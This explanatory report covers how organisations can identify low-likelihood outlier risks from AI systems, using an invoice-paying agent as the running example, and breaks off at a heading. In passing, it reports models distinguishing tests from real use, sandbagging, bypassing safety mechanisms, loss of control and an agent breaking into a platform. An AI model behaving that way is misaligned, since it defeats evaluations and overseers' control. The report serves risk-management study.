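# Identifying low-likelihood outlier risks from AI systems in organisational risk assessment

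## What outlier risks are and how a risk assessment can miss them

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) usually work out what could go wrong through a risk assessment. They list the possible harms, judge how likely and how severe each one is, and decide what to do. An outlier risk is one that they judge unlikely, or that nobody has yet seen happen, but whose harm would be severe enough to matter. A salient risk, by contrast, comes readily to mind because it happens often, happened recently, made the news or appears in a rule. Flood managers, insurers and spacecraft engineers have long had to plan for events outside their own experience, and much of the evidence on outlier risks comes from their fields.

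Suppose a company uses an AI agent in its accounts department. An agent is a program, here built on a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. This one handles 200,000 invoices a month. It reads them, emails suppliers and makes payments. The company rents the model from a developer and has connected it to a mailbox, the supplier records and a bank account. Its finance staff could quickly name the salient risks: the agent might misread an amount, pay the same bill twice, or pay a fraudster posing as a supplier.

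The outliers take longer to find. Likelihood means the probability that a harm occurs in a stated period, so the volume of work affects what counts as an outlier. The company's agent handles 2.4 million invoices a year. If an odd behaviour has an independent one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each invoice, it has about a 91% chance of occurring at least once in a year.

### Where in the process a risk goes missing

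*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into five stages, following the general standard ISO 31000. (The standard is under revision and had reached a committee draft by March 2026.) In planning, the organisation decides what the assessment covers, what it is for and how much risk is acceptable. In identification, people look for hazards, meaning properties or conditions of the system that can cause harm if triggered, and for the events and consequences that could follow. They describe the risks they find in a risk register, the organisation's list of identified risks. In analysis, they assign each entry a likelihood and a severity. In evaluation, they compare the entries with the limits set during planning, and in mitigation, they reduce the risks that exceed those limits.

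The steps after identification cover only the risks listed in the register. If the company's analysts give a risk a likelihood of 1% when it should be 5%, a reviewer can challenge the figure, but a risk that nobody listed has no figure to review, and nobody has the responsibility or budget to manage it. The process repeats, so the company may add the missing risk later because of monitoring or an accident, though in the second case the accident will already have happened.

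In *Technical Risk Identification at Program Inception*, Hsu and Weir (2014) observe that the problems that hit American space programmes had often never been identified as risks, so nobody applied the tools for managing them. They wrote the report with contributors from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and other contractors. They give no count, and the claim rests on the contributors' experience and collective judgement. But these organisations had mature procedures and expensive hardware, so it is hard to blame the omissions on carelessness.

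A company can also exclude a risk before identification begins, through how it defines the system. If it defines the system as "the payment function", nobody will examine the emails that the agent writes to suppliers, although an email can commit the company to a price. Ziosi and colleagues point out that organisations have little guidance on where to draw this boundary when a system combines parts from several vendors, and no standard way to list what depends on what. They expect blind spots where components connect.

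### Rare, imagined and unimagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible catastrophes into events that have already happened, events that someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and events that nobody has imagined. These categories work just as well for one company's outlier risks.

Conventional payment software rarely sends out a whole month's payment run twice, but it has happened. The finance department can therefore find out roughly how often it happens and how much of the money comes back, although this is difficult because there are few cases to draw on.

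Now suppose that an update to the rented model makes the agent accept any emailed change of bank details, and that it redirects payments for thousands of suppliers in one night. The company has never seen this happen, but because somebody has described it, people can argue about it, test for it and put a rough figure on it. American insurers make such estimates under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a question from the programme's 2024 request for data, in which insurers have to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over central Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning. The scenario includes the street corner and the wind speed, but insurers have no past claims from such a bomb to consult.

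An unimagined risk is one that nobody in the organisation has yet described, so any example written here for the invoice agent would no longer qualify. *Computer-Supported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (Leidner, 2015) gives an example from another business. Software at Thomson Reuters searched news archives for sentences connecting a company with a type of risk, and it put civil unrest on the register of Starbucks. The entry looked like an error until someone read the evidence, which was that student protesters had used a Starbucks café with a central location and free internet as their base for organising a demonstration. Leidner doubts that a boardroom meeting starting from an empty spreadsheet would have identified this risk.

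The journalists who covered the protest knew about it. A risk that nobody inside a company has imagined can already be published elsewhere. A firm that rents its AI model should expect many cases like that, because the developer and outside researchers have studied the model for longer than the firm has. Reading and asking around will uncover these risks, but not ones that nobody has described. Leidner concedes that text-search software cannot find a risk that is impossible to anticipate.

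This sorting rests on a distinction between two kinds of ignorance. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that advanced AI adds a deeper problem, because the list itself is incomplete. They draw a comparison with medicine, where a regulator who fears that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, how doctors detect it and what it costs. The regulator doesn't know how often the drug causes it, but trials can provide that rate. With AI, the regulator may not know what kind of harm to look for.

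The difference shows in the mathematics that insurers use. In a simple model, the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events up to that time and each Z is the loss from one event. To use the formula an analyst must specify how large the losses tend to be, and that requires some idea of what the events are. An analyst who leaves out a whole class of event still gets an answer. It is the answer that would be correct if that class had a probability of zero. Omission is therefore a very strong estimate, which nobody has defended and which nobody may even know they have made.

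Carpenter and colleagues use the phrase "Lucretius problem" for the habit that makes such gaps likely: people infer future risks only from past experience.

### The label "low-likelihood"

Specialists disagree about whether some AI risks are low-likelihood. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that some risks at the frontier of AI already cause documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. An uncertain risk is not necessarily an unlikely one, and some specialists put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI far too high to call them low-likelihood.

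The company with the invoice agent faces a smaller version of the same problem. It may call a serious failure improbable after three months without an incident, even though a harm with a steady 10% chance per year would cause no incident in the first three months about 97% of the time.

Even when the label is right for each risk, it can be badly wrong for all of them together. Suppose the company faces fifty independent outlier risks, each with a probability of 0.5% a year, or about once in two centuries. The chance that none occurs in a year is 0.995^50, or about 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of at least one within the year, and the figure passes 70% over five years. All fifty could sit in the lowest row of a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, and a rule that drops everything below 1% a year would drop them all. If the register listed only thirty of the fifty, a correct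 calculation from it would give a 14% chance of at least one within the year, instead of 22%.

The chance of at least one harm depends on whether the harms are independent. If one shared cause, such as a faulty model update, always set off all fifty together, that chance would fall to 0.5%, but the company would face all fifty at once.

People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, report an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was a tenth red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most preferred the single draw, which had a 50% chance of winning, although the seven tries had a 52% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people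 start from the small probability of one event and do not adjust far enough upwards. They add that a complex system such as a reactor malfunctions if any essential part fails, so people will tend to underestimate how often the whole system fails.

### What makes AI systems harder to assess

Much of this would hold for a bridge or a bank. Several features of present AI systems make the listing of risks harder still.

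One reason a risk assessment can miss outlier risks is the breadth of general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues define as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, often after adaptation to a particular field. A conventional invoice program can fail only at the tasks it performs. The company's agent runs on a model that can also write computer code, negotiate and give tax advice, and a supplier's email might prompt it to do any of these. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers developed the classical techniques for finding hazards while working on bounded systems with predictable behaviour, and that these techniques are harder to apply to general-purpose AI.

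Nobody can work out an AI model's behaviour from its design, either. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes current models as "grown" because developers supply data and computing power, and an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers to fit the data, without any engineer specifying the internal logic. The result is emergent behaviour, which developers neither designed nor predicted. Touzet and colleagues say that observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to establish how it will behave in other settings or when it interacts with users and other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

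The system can also change after the assessment. Developers release new versions frequently, and a growing share of the improvement comes from work on a model after its initial training, according to Bengio and colleagues. The company may receive a new model without changing its own software. Its risk register then describes the old model, and an entry that was accurate in spring may overstate or understate the risk by autumn.

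Copies of a model also fail together, a risk that is easy to underrate because it barely shows in ordinary error statistics. If a team of clerks processes 200,000 invoices a month and each clerk makes mistakes independently, at a rate of one invoice in a thousand, the company sees about 200 errors every month and learns to catch them. An agent that makes no mistakes except in one month out of a thousand, when some trigger causes it to mishandle every invoice, has the same long-run average. But the company would most probably see a spotless record for years, with about an 11% chance in any decade of 200,000 bad payments in a single month. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. When every invoice passes through the same model, though, the trigger needs to occur only once to cause many errors, and other firms that rent the model may suffer the same failure on the same day.

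Finally, many harms arise out of view of the people who know the model best. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often assess a model early in its life, but many serious harms appear only after other firms have built it into products and used it at scale. The developer of the rented model has never seen the company's approval rules, and the accounts department knows almost nothing about how the model was trained, so both may miss a hazard that depends on the rules and the training together.

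### Why people leave risks off the list

People can leave some risks out of an assessment because of how memory works. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter. But it is much easier to search for words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people judged the first position more common for most of the letters. In related versions of the experiment, offering money for accuracy did not change the results.

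Tversky and Kahneman also extend the idea from letters to one-off events such as disasters, though they say this part is speculative. They suggest that people judge how likely such an event is by trying to build a scenario that leads from the present to the outcome. If no reasonable scenario occurs to them, they treat the outcome as impossible or very unlikely. The scenarios people do build tend to be simple, with one or two obvious things changing and everything else staying the same. A compelling scenario can also keep people from thinking of others, so a workshop on the invoice agent that opens with a story about a fraudster may keep producing fraud scenarios.

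They also cite evidence from outside the laboratory, a 1962 study of flood plain management by the geographer Robert Kates. Kates found that managers seemed to worry about losses only up to the size of the floods they had recently lived through. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the two psychologists add that people can grossly underestimate the risk of an undertaking when its dangers are hard to conceive or do not come to mind.

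People sometimes overestimate rare dangers rather than neglect them. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur, and found that they overestimated the small frequencies and underestimated the large ones. They also exaggerated the frequency of certain specific causes. The researchers had already named the causes, which may be why people did not neglect the rare ones. An assessor can give too much weight to a rare danger that someone has pointed out, but gives none to a danger that nobody has mentioned. A risk register might well devote a page to a catastrophe from the newspapers and omit a less dramatic failure that would bankrupt the firm.

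People also do not reliably notice gaps in a list of risks. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches, usually with a last branch for all other causes. In *Fault Trees*, a 2012 reprint of work from 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that both students and experienced mechanics were insensitive to what the researchers had left out of a tree. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) explain that when researchers remove branches, people fail to move the full probability of the missing causes to "all other". The parallel with a company's risk register is loose, because the participants were reading someone else's diagram and a company writes its own register. But most of the people who approve a register did not write it either, and experience did not protect the mechanics from this error.

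Risk lists are also often based on earlier lists. Leidner writes that companies often copy and paste the risks in their filings to the American financial regulator from competitors' filings, and that teams who start from a blank sheet in a meeting are likely to capture only the more obvious cases. He offers no figures for either claim, and his employer had its own automated alternative, but both claims seem plausible. Published catalogues of AI risks are a better source to copy from. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that these catalogues can give a misleading sense of completeness. They add that databases of AI incidents, which depend largely on voluntary reports, may favour the most publicised events over the most probable or most severe.

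A risk can also be missed because no department considers it its job. Departments mostly formed around losses that organisations had already suffered, so finance handles fraud and security handles break-ins. If the invoice agent and a supplier's own AI agent were to drift, over hundreds of emails, into terms that neither firm intended, finance might call it a procurement problem, procurement might call it a software problem, and the software team might refer everyone to the developer. Hsu and Weir list these "not in my backyard" boundaries among seven barriers to identification. Delegating the whole task does not solve the problem. The National Academies' *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005) places the duty on a project's owner, and warns that handing it to a contractor or to one member of staff rarely works and may only make it look as if the task has been done.

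People who do think of an outlier risk may still keep it to themselves. Hsu and Weir describe managers who cap the number of risks or set quotas for how many may rank as high, and engineers who suppress any risk for which they can see no remedy. Buyers tend to favour the bid that looks least risky, and the programme then starts from that bid's overly optimistic picture of risk. Hsu and Weir also quote Daniel Galorath's remark that overworked managers can unintentionally signal that they do not want to hear about anything new. When a team departs from its own rules without suffering for it, doing so gradually becomes normal and the team stops seeing it as a risk.

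Incentives in the accounts department also discourage employees from raising the risk. An employee who raises the bank-details scenario is asking colleagues to accept weeks of extra testing right away and perhaps a later launch. If the precaution works, nobody can show that anything would have gone wrong without it. If the risk is 0.5% a year, an employee who says nothing will look right in 199 years out of 200, on average.

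## What rules and company frameworks require, and what companies do

Employees have little to gain from raising an unlikely risk, so it matters whether outside rules require the company to look for such risks. The European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. Its AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. These risks come specifically from the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the businesses that build on those models. The Act does not specify a method, but in July 2025 a group of independent experts set one out in a voluntary code of practice.

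The legal definition leaves out many outlier risks. If the invoice agent bankrupted one company, the harm would not be systemic, but it might be if the same fault occurred in every firm that rents the model.

### The European code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess. A model might help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. People might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model. It might enable large-scale cyberattacks. It might also enable the manipulation of whole populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

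Measure 2.1 also requires the developer to look for systemic risks beyond these four. The developer first lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office or the Office's scientific advisers. It then considers whether each harm would arrive quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse, and what in the model or its surroundings could cause it. On that basis, it decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

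An appendix helps with the question about causes by listing 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model's release or surroundings that could be a source of risk. The drafters describe the list as incomplete. One of the tendencies is poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems. A developer reading that entry might well think of two companies' agents gradually settling on terms that neither company wanted, which the heading "society as a whole" would probably not bring to mind.

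The suggested ways of gathering general information include web searches, literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts or members of the public. Most of these will find only risks that somebody has already described.

Under Measure 2.2, the developer then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified, describing how a chain of events could lead from a hazard to a harm. Samwald and colleagues let the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided the number and level of detail are "appropriate". Because the scenarios come after identification, they mainly add detail to risks already on the list.

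Measure 3.2 comes closest to requiring developers to look for unexpected behaviour. Signatories must include open-ended testing, which is not limited to behaviours chosen in advance. But the measure ties this testing to a risk that the developer has already identified, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of that risk. A team assessing cyberattacks must probe for surprising hacking behaviour, but no one has to test how the model bargains with another model over prices. If the cyber team happens to notice something odd in the model's bargaining, the finding can still reach the list, because Measure 2.1 requires the developer to consider relevant information about its model. Samwald and colleagues also tell signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, so the AI Office could argue for broader testing, though the wording alone does not settle whether signatories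 must do it.

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor models after release. The drafters suggest user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults) and watching public forums. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. Outside researchers bring their own questions, so this access may do more to uncover unimagined risks than another round of the developer's usual tests. Signatories don't have to provide it for models they can show to be about as safe as an earlier model, or safer.

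The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers must consider near misses when they search for risks, and a near miss can oblige them to review their whole safety framework or update their report on a model. However, the duty to notify the authorities covers only serious incidents. The AI Office receives data on near misses in an incident report, if the developer sees a connection to the incident, or in an updated model report. It may not learn of a near miss that the developer considers unimportant.

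The code also gives developers a reason to keep the list short. For each systemic risk they identify, they must develop scenarios, run tests, build a risk model, estimate likelihood and severity, monitor the risk and set a standard for deciding whether it is acceptable. A developer that finds nothing beyond the four compulsory risks does this work only for those four. It must still describe its search in its report to the AI Office, so an official can ask why it found no others.

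### What the EU can enforce since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

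The Commission enforces the Act, while the code is voluntary. Skipping open-ended testing does not by itself break the law if the developer can show that it assesses systemic risks adequately in another way. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, so it has to demonstrate compliance in other ways.

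The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing such risks. Their answers could in principle show how hard they have looked for unlisted risks.

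Whether officials will pursue this depends partly on staffing. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who put the Office's staff at 145, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Days before the new powers began, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, told Soares that cyber risks were a possible place to start. She also warned regulators against ignoring biological and loss-of-control risks merely because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. A small office that set its priorities by recent news would make the same mistake as the flood managers who prepared for the last flood.

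California's narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would arise in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. Harm that arises in any other way is excluded, regardless of the number of deaths.

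### How developers choose the risks in their frameworks

The Californian law builds on the safety frameworks that developers were already writing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The developer picks a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and adds safeguards once a model reaches a defined level, so an ability that nobody picked has no threshold and may not be tested.

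OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the list was almost certainly incomplete, and promised a continual process for identifying and analysing "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody yet knew about. It also made its Preparedness team responsible for research, evaluation, monitoring and forecasting, with regular reports to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

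The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced that promise with five criteria. The company gives priority to a capability if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories meet these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The criteria make sense for deciding where to spend a testing budget, but they are poorly suited to finding outlier risks, because "plausible" means that someone can already trace a path from the capability to the harm, and "measurable" means that someone can build a test. A risk that nobody has imagined fails both criteria, however severe it is.

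OpenAI also has "research categories" for areas that it understands less well or cannot yet test properly. The Decoder's news report on the change, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, gives as examples autonomous replication, sandbagging (when a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test) and the bypassing of safety mechanisms. Somebody has already thought of these risks, and grouping them separately keeps them from being dropped merely because no good test exists. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the European code and the Californian law, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

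Anthropic has moved away from a framework based mainly on thresholds. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in February, requires the company to publish regular Risk Reports on how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and its safeguards. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July (Anthropic, 2026). An argument about overall risk can take in new evidence more easily than a table of thresholds can. But in the first Risk Report, Anthropic focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". That may be the best use of limited staff, but it leaves the search for less obvious risks to some other process.

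Outside reviewers might notice risks that a company's risk report omits. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body the company set up, to request external reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. But reviewers may never ask about omitted risks if their instructions are only to check the argument about each listed one.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It also set out an approach to models that might undermine human control. Five months earlier, OpenAI had moved the other way and removed persuasion from its tracked categories. The European code now limits the effect of such differences, because OpenAI signed it and must assess harmful manipulation whether or not its own framework tracks it.

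Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and its criteria for including a risk were much like OpenAI's. Meta described exercises in which internal and external experts work out how people might misuse its models. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. One of its release criteria was that a model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A fixed benchmark gives a clear pass or fail on the kind of lying it contains, but it does not detect other ways people could lose control of a model.

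Each of the five companies decides whether to add risks to its list. It can leave a risk off without an outsider's agreement unless a law or the European code names that risk.

### Scores for identifying unknown risks

SaferAI has graded how well frameworks deal with this problem. It divides risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance, and has a separate criterion for unknown risks under identification. To score well, a developer must commit to having both its own staff and outsiders do open-ended testing for risks outside its list, and must explain how the testers will work and why they are qualified.

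In July 2025, OpenAI scored 3% on this criterion, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 0%. The five companies' overall scores were also low but much higher, from 18% for xAI to 35% for Anthropic.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues extended the assessment to twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), using 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies scored near zero on identifying unknown risks, one of the few gaps that nearly all of them shared. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52% overall. Developers could therefore improve considerably on most subjects by copying their competitors, but they would find almost no existing practice to copy for identifying unknown risks.

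Developers can reasonably reply that these scores grade published commitments, and that a company can do more than it promises. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model. Developers regularly use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and several pay bug bounties. A score of 0% therefore means that SaferAI found no relevant commitment in the framework, and is weak evidence about what the company's testers do in practice. SaferAI also wrote the scoring rules and campaigns for firm enforcement of the AI Act.

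However, much of this extra work addresses risks already on the list, which weakens the reply. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could bypass its ChatGPT agent's safeguards on ten questions about biological and chemical dangers using a single method. This is a sensible way to test a safeguard, but entrants were looking for a failure that OpenAI had described in advance, in a domain that its framework already tracked.

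Companies can also easily drop an unpublished practice when a launch date approaches, and outsiders would not know. They can drop a published promise too, as OpenAI did with "unknown unknowns", but people can see that it has gone. The July 2025 marks are partly out of date because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but they are still relevant to OpenAI, whose framework dates from April 2025.

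The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades companies on a broader range of evidence, including their answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the highest overall grade among eight developers was a C+, and none scored above a D on planning for existential risks. The index doesn't grade finding unlisted risks separately, so it can't show whether actual practice is better than SaferAI's marks suggest.

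### What applies to organisations that deploy AI

The company with the invoice agent has signed no code and has no safety framework. Under the AI Act, the duty to run a risk management system falls mainly on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as one. Even for high-risk systems, the Act refers to "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, which is little help with risks no one has imagined. These rules have been postponed until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026).

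The company can still benefit from the developer's duties. Under the European code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they tell businesses that use their models how to report serious incidents. The European Commission has also opened a channel for firms that build AI systems on another company's model to report suspected breaches by that model's developer. These routes give an accounts department somewhere to report bizarre behaviour by the agent.

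The company would have to rely on voluntary guidance for its own risk assessment. ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard from 2023, applies the general method of ISO 31000 to AI. An organisation following it identifies its assets first, then the sources of risk, the events that could follow, the controls already in place and the consequences. Starting with assets helps with outlier risks, because people can ask what would destroy something valuable before they have a particular failure in mind. The invoice company might list its cash, its supplier records and its power to make binding agreements. The last would lead it to consider the agent's emails. An annex to the standard lists typical sources of risk in AI systems, including a complex environment, the level of automation and a lack of transparency.

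The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals with unforeseen risks more directly. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations have people and procedures in place to regularly identify "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks, based partly on how a system performs in actual use. It also recommends recording risks that nobody can measure, whereas OpenAI's admission test gives priority to those the company can measure. NIST also advises having a procedure for responding when an organisation discovers a previously unknown risk.

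The invoice company could follow that last recommendation at little expense. Somebody needs the authority to stop the agent at any hour without first proving what has gone wrong, and staff need a way to pay urgent bills while it is off. Neither measure requires anyone to have predicted the failure. But NIST's guidance is voluntary and gives no figure for how much searching is enough, so a company could satisfy the wording by adding the work to one employee's existing full-time job.

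Some evidence of what organisations do comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs its reporting scheme and published the first 20 reports in April 2025. Participants included the large AI laboratories, the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, and the Japanese technology firms Fujitsu and NEC. In *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025), the OECD describes organisations using a mixture of technical tests, adversarial testing, expert review and user feedback.

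These are the same kinds of methods the laboratories use, so at least some businesses outside that group have adopted them. The reports give little evidence of how often such work finds a risk that was missing from the register. Organisations write their own answers and choose whether to take part, and a firm that has never thought about outlier risks is unlikely to volunteer a public report on how it manages them.

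## Finding hazards by examining the system part by part

In expert review and red-teaming, participants decide where to look. Engineers in chemical plants, aviation and car making have procedures that specify this in advance. An analyst draws the system as a set of parts, steps or commands and asks the same short list of questions about each one. This is tedious, but it makes the analyst consider what happens if, for example, an invoice-processing agent changes too many supplier records, even if that has never been in the news.

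Few organisations examine AI systems part by part to find hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) attributes the low uptake of such methods among software teams that build on machine learning to the labour involved and the need for experienced safety engineers.

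### Checklists of known AI risks

The quickest structured method is to go through a taxonomy (a classified list of risks) and ask whether each entry could happen here. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommend taxonomies, partly because these supply material for other methods.

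Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere merged many existing classifications into the AI Risk Repository. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes how the repository sorts risks by cause (who or what brings the harm about, whether on purpose, and when) and by domain. The seven domains are unfair or toxic output; breaches of privacy or security; false information; deliberate misuse; human–computer interaction; damage to society, the economy or the environment; and "AI safety, failures and limitations".

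The invoice company could limit each causal question to two answers: a person or the AI, on purpose or not, before or after launch. That gives eight combinations, or 56 prompts across the seven domains. The familiar fraudster fits the combination "a person, on purpose, after launch". The prompt "the AI, by accident, after launch, human–computer interaction" might lead somebody to ask what happens once staff approve the agent's payment batches without reading them.

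A taxonomy can only help assessors find risks that somebody has already classified, and its entries are broad. The entry "AI safety, failures and limitations" covers almost everything that could go wrong with the agent, so it gives them little help in identifying specific hazards.

### Guide words: HAZOP and SWIFT

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks much narrower questions. The process industries have used the method since the 1970s, according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016). *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts it to systems that learn from data. The team divides the system into operations, called nodes, and lists each node's attributes, such as amount or timing. It then combines every attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "as well as", "other than" and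 "early". Each combination describes a departure from the designers' intent, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it.

One node of the invoice agent is "change a supplier's bank details", since suppliers do move banks and write to say so.

| Attribute and guide word | Question | Hazard found |
|---|---|---|
| Request: "no" | What if the agent changes details that no supplier asked it to change? | It treats an account number printed on an invoice as a request |
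| Number of records: "more" | What if it changes far more records than usual in one run? | While clearing a backlog, it overwrites many suppliers' bank details, and payments go astray in bulk |
| New details: "part of" | What if it enters only some of them? | A new account number sits beside an old bank code |
| Account holder: "other than" | What if the account belongs to someone else? | Two suppliers with similar names swap accounts |
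| Timing: "early" | What if the change comes too soon? | Money goes to an account that is not yet open |

To illustrate the second row, suppose finance freezes changes to supplier records for two months while it moves to new accounting software, and 600 requests pile up. A manager tells the agent to clear them. The agent writes a short program that pairs a list of suppliers with a list of new accounts. One supplier has withdrawn its request, so the lists are misaligned by one line, and every supplier below that point receives the next one's account number. The accounts are all genuine, so unless the bank compares names with account numbers, the next payment run sends hundreds of suppliers' money to other suppliers.

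The three risks that finance first named would not have led the team to this hazard, because it involves no fraud, incorrect amounts or duplicate payments. The team can now add it to the register, but will need other methods to estimate its probability and the loss it could cause.

HAZOP is good at finding outliers of this kind, in which an ordinary step happens on a very large scale, but it is slow. Ten nodes with four attributes each and seven guide words produce 280 questions, which take 14 hours at three minutes each. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that the number of combinations can become unmanageable, and that results are doubtful when the boundary of the study is vague. The results also depend heavily on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together.

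The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) is a similar but lighter method. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as guided brainstorming that combines guide words such as "timing" and "amount" with "what if" questions. A team can ask these questions about the whole system at once. Asking "What if the agent restarts after a long stoppage?" would bring up the backlog in a minute or two, but someone would still have to think of the slipped list.

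### Starting from a part or from a harm

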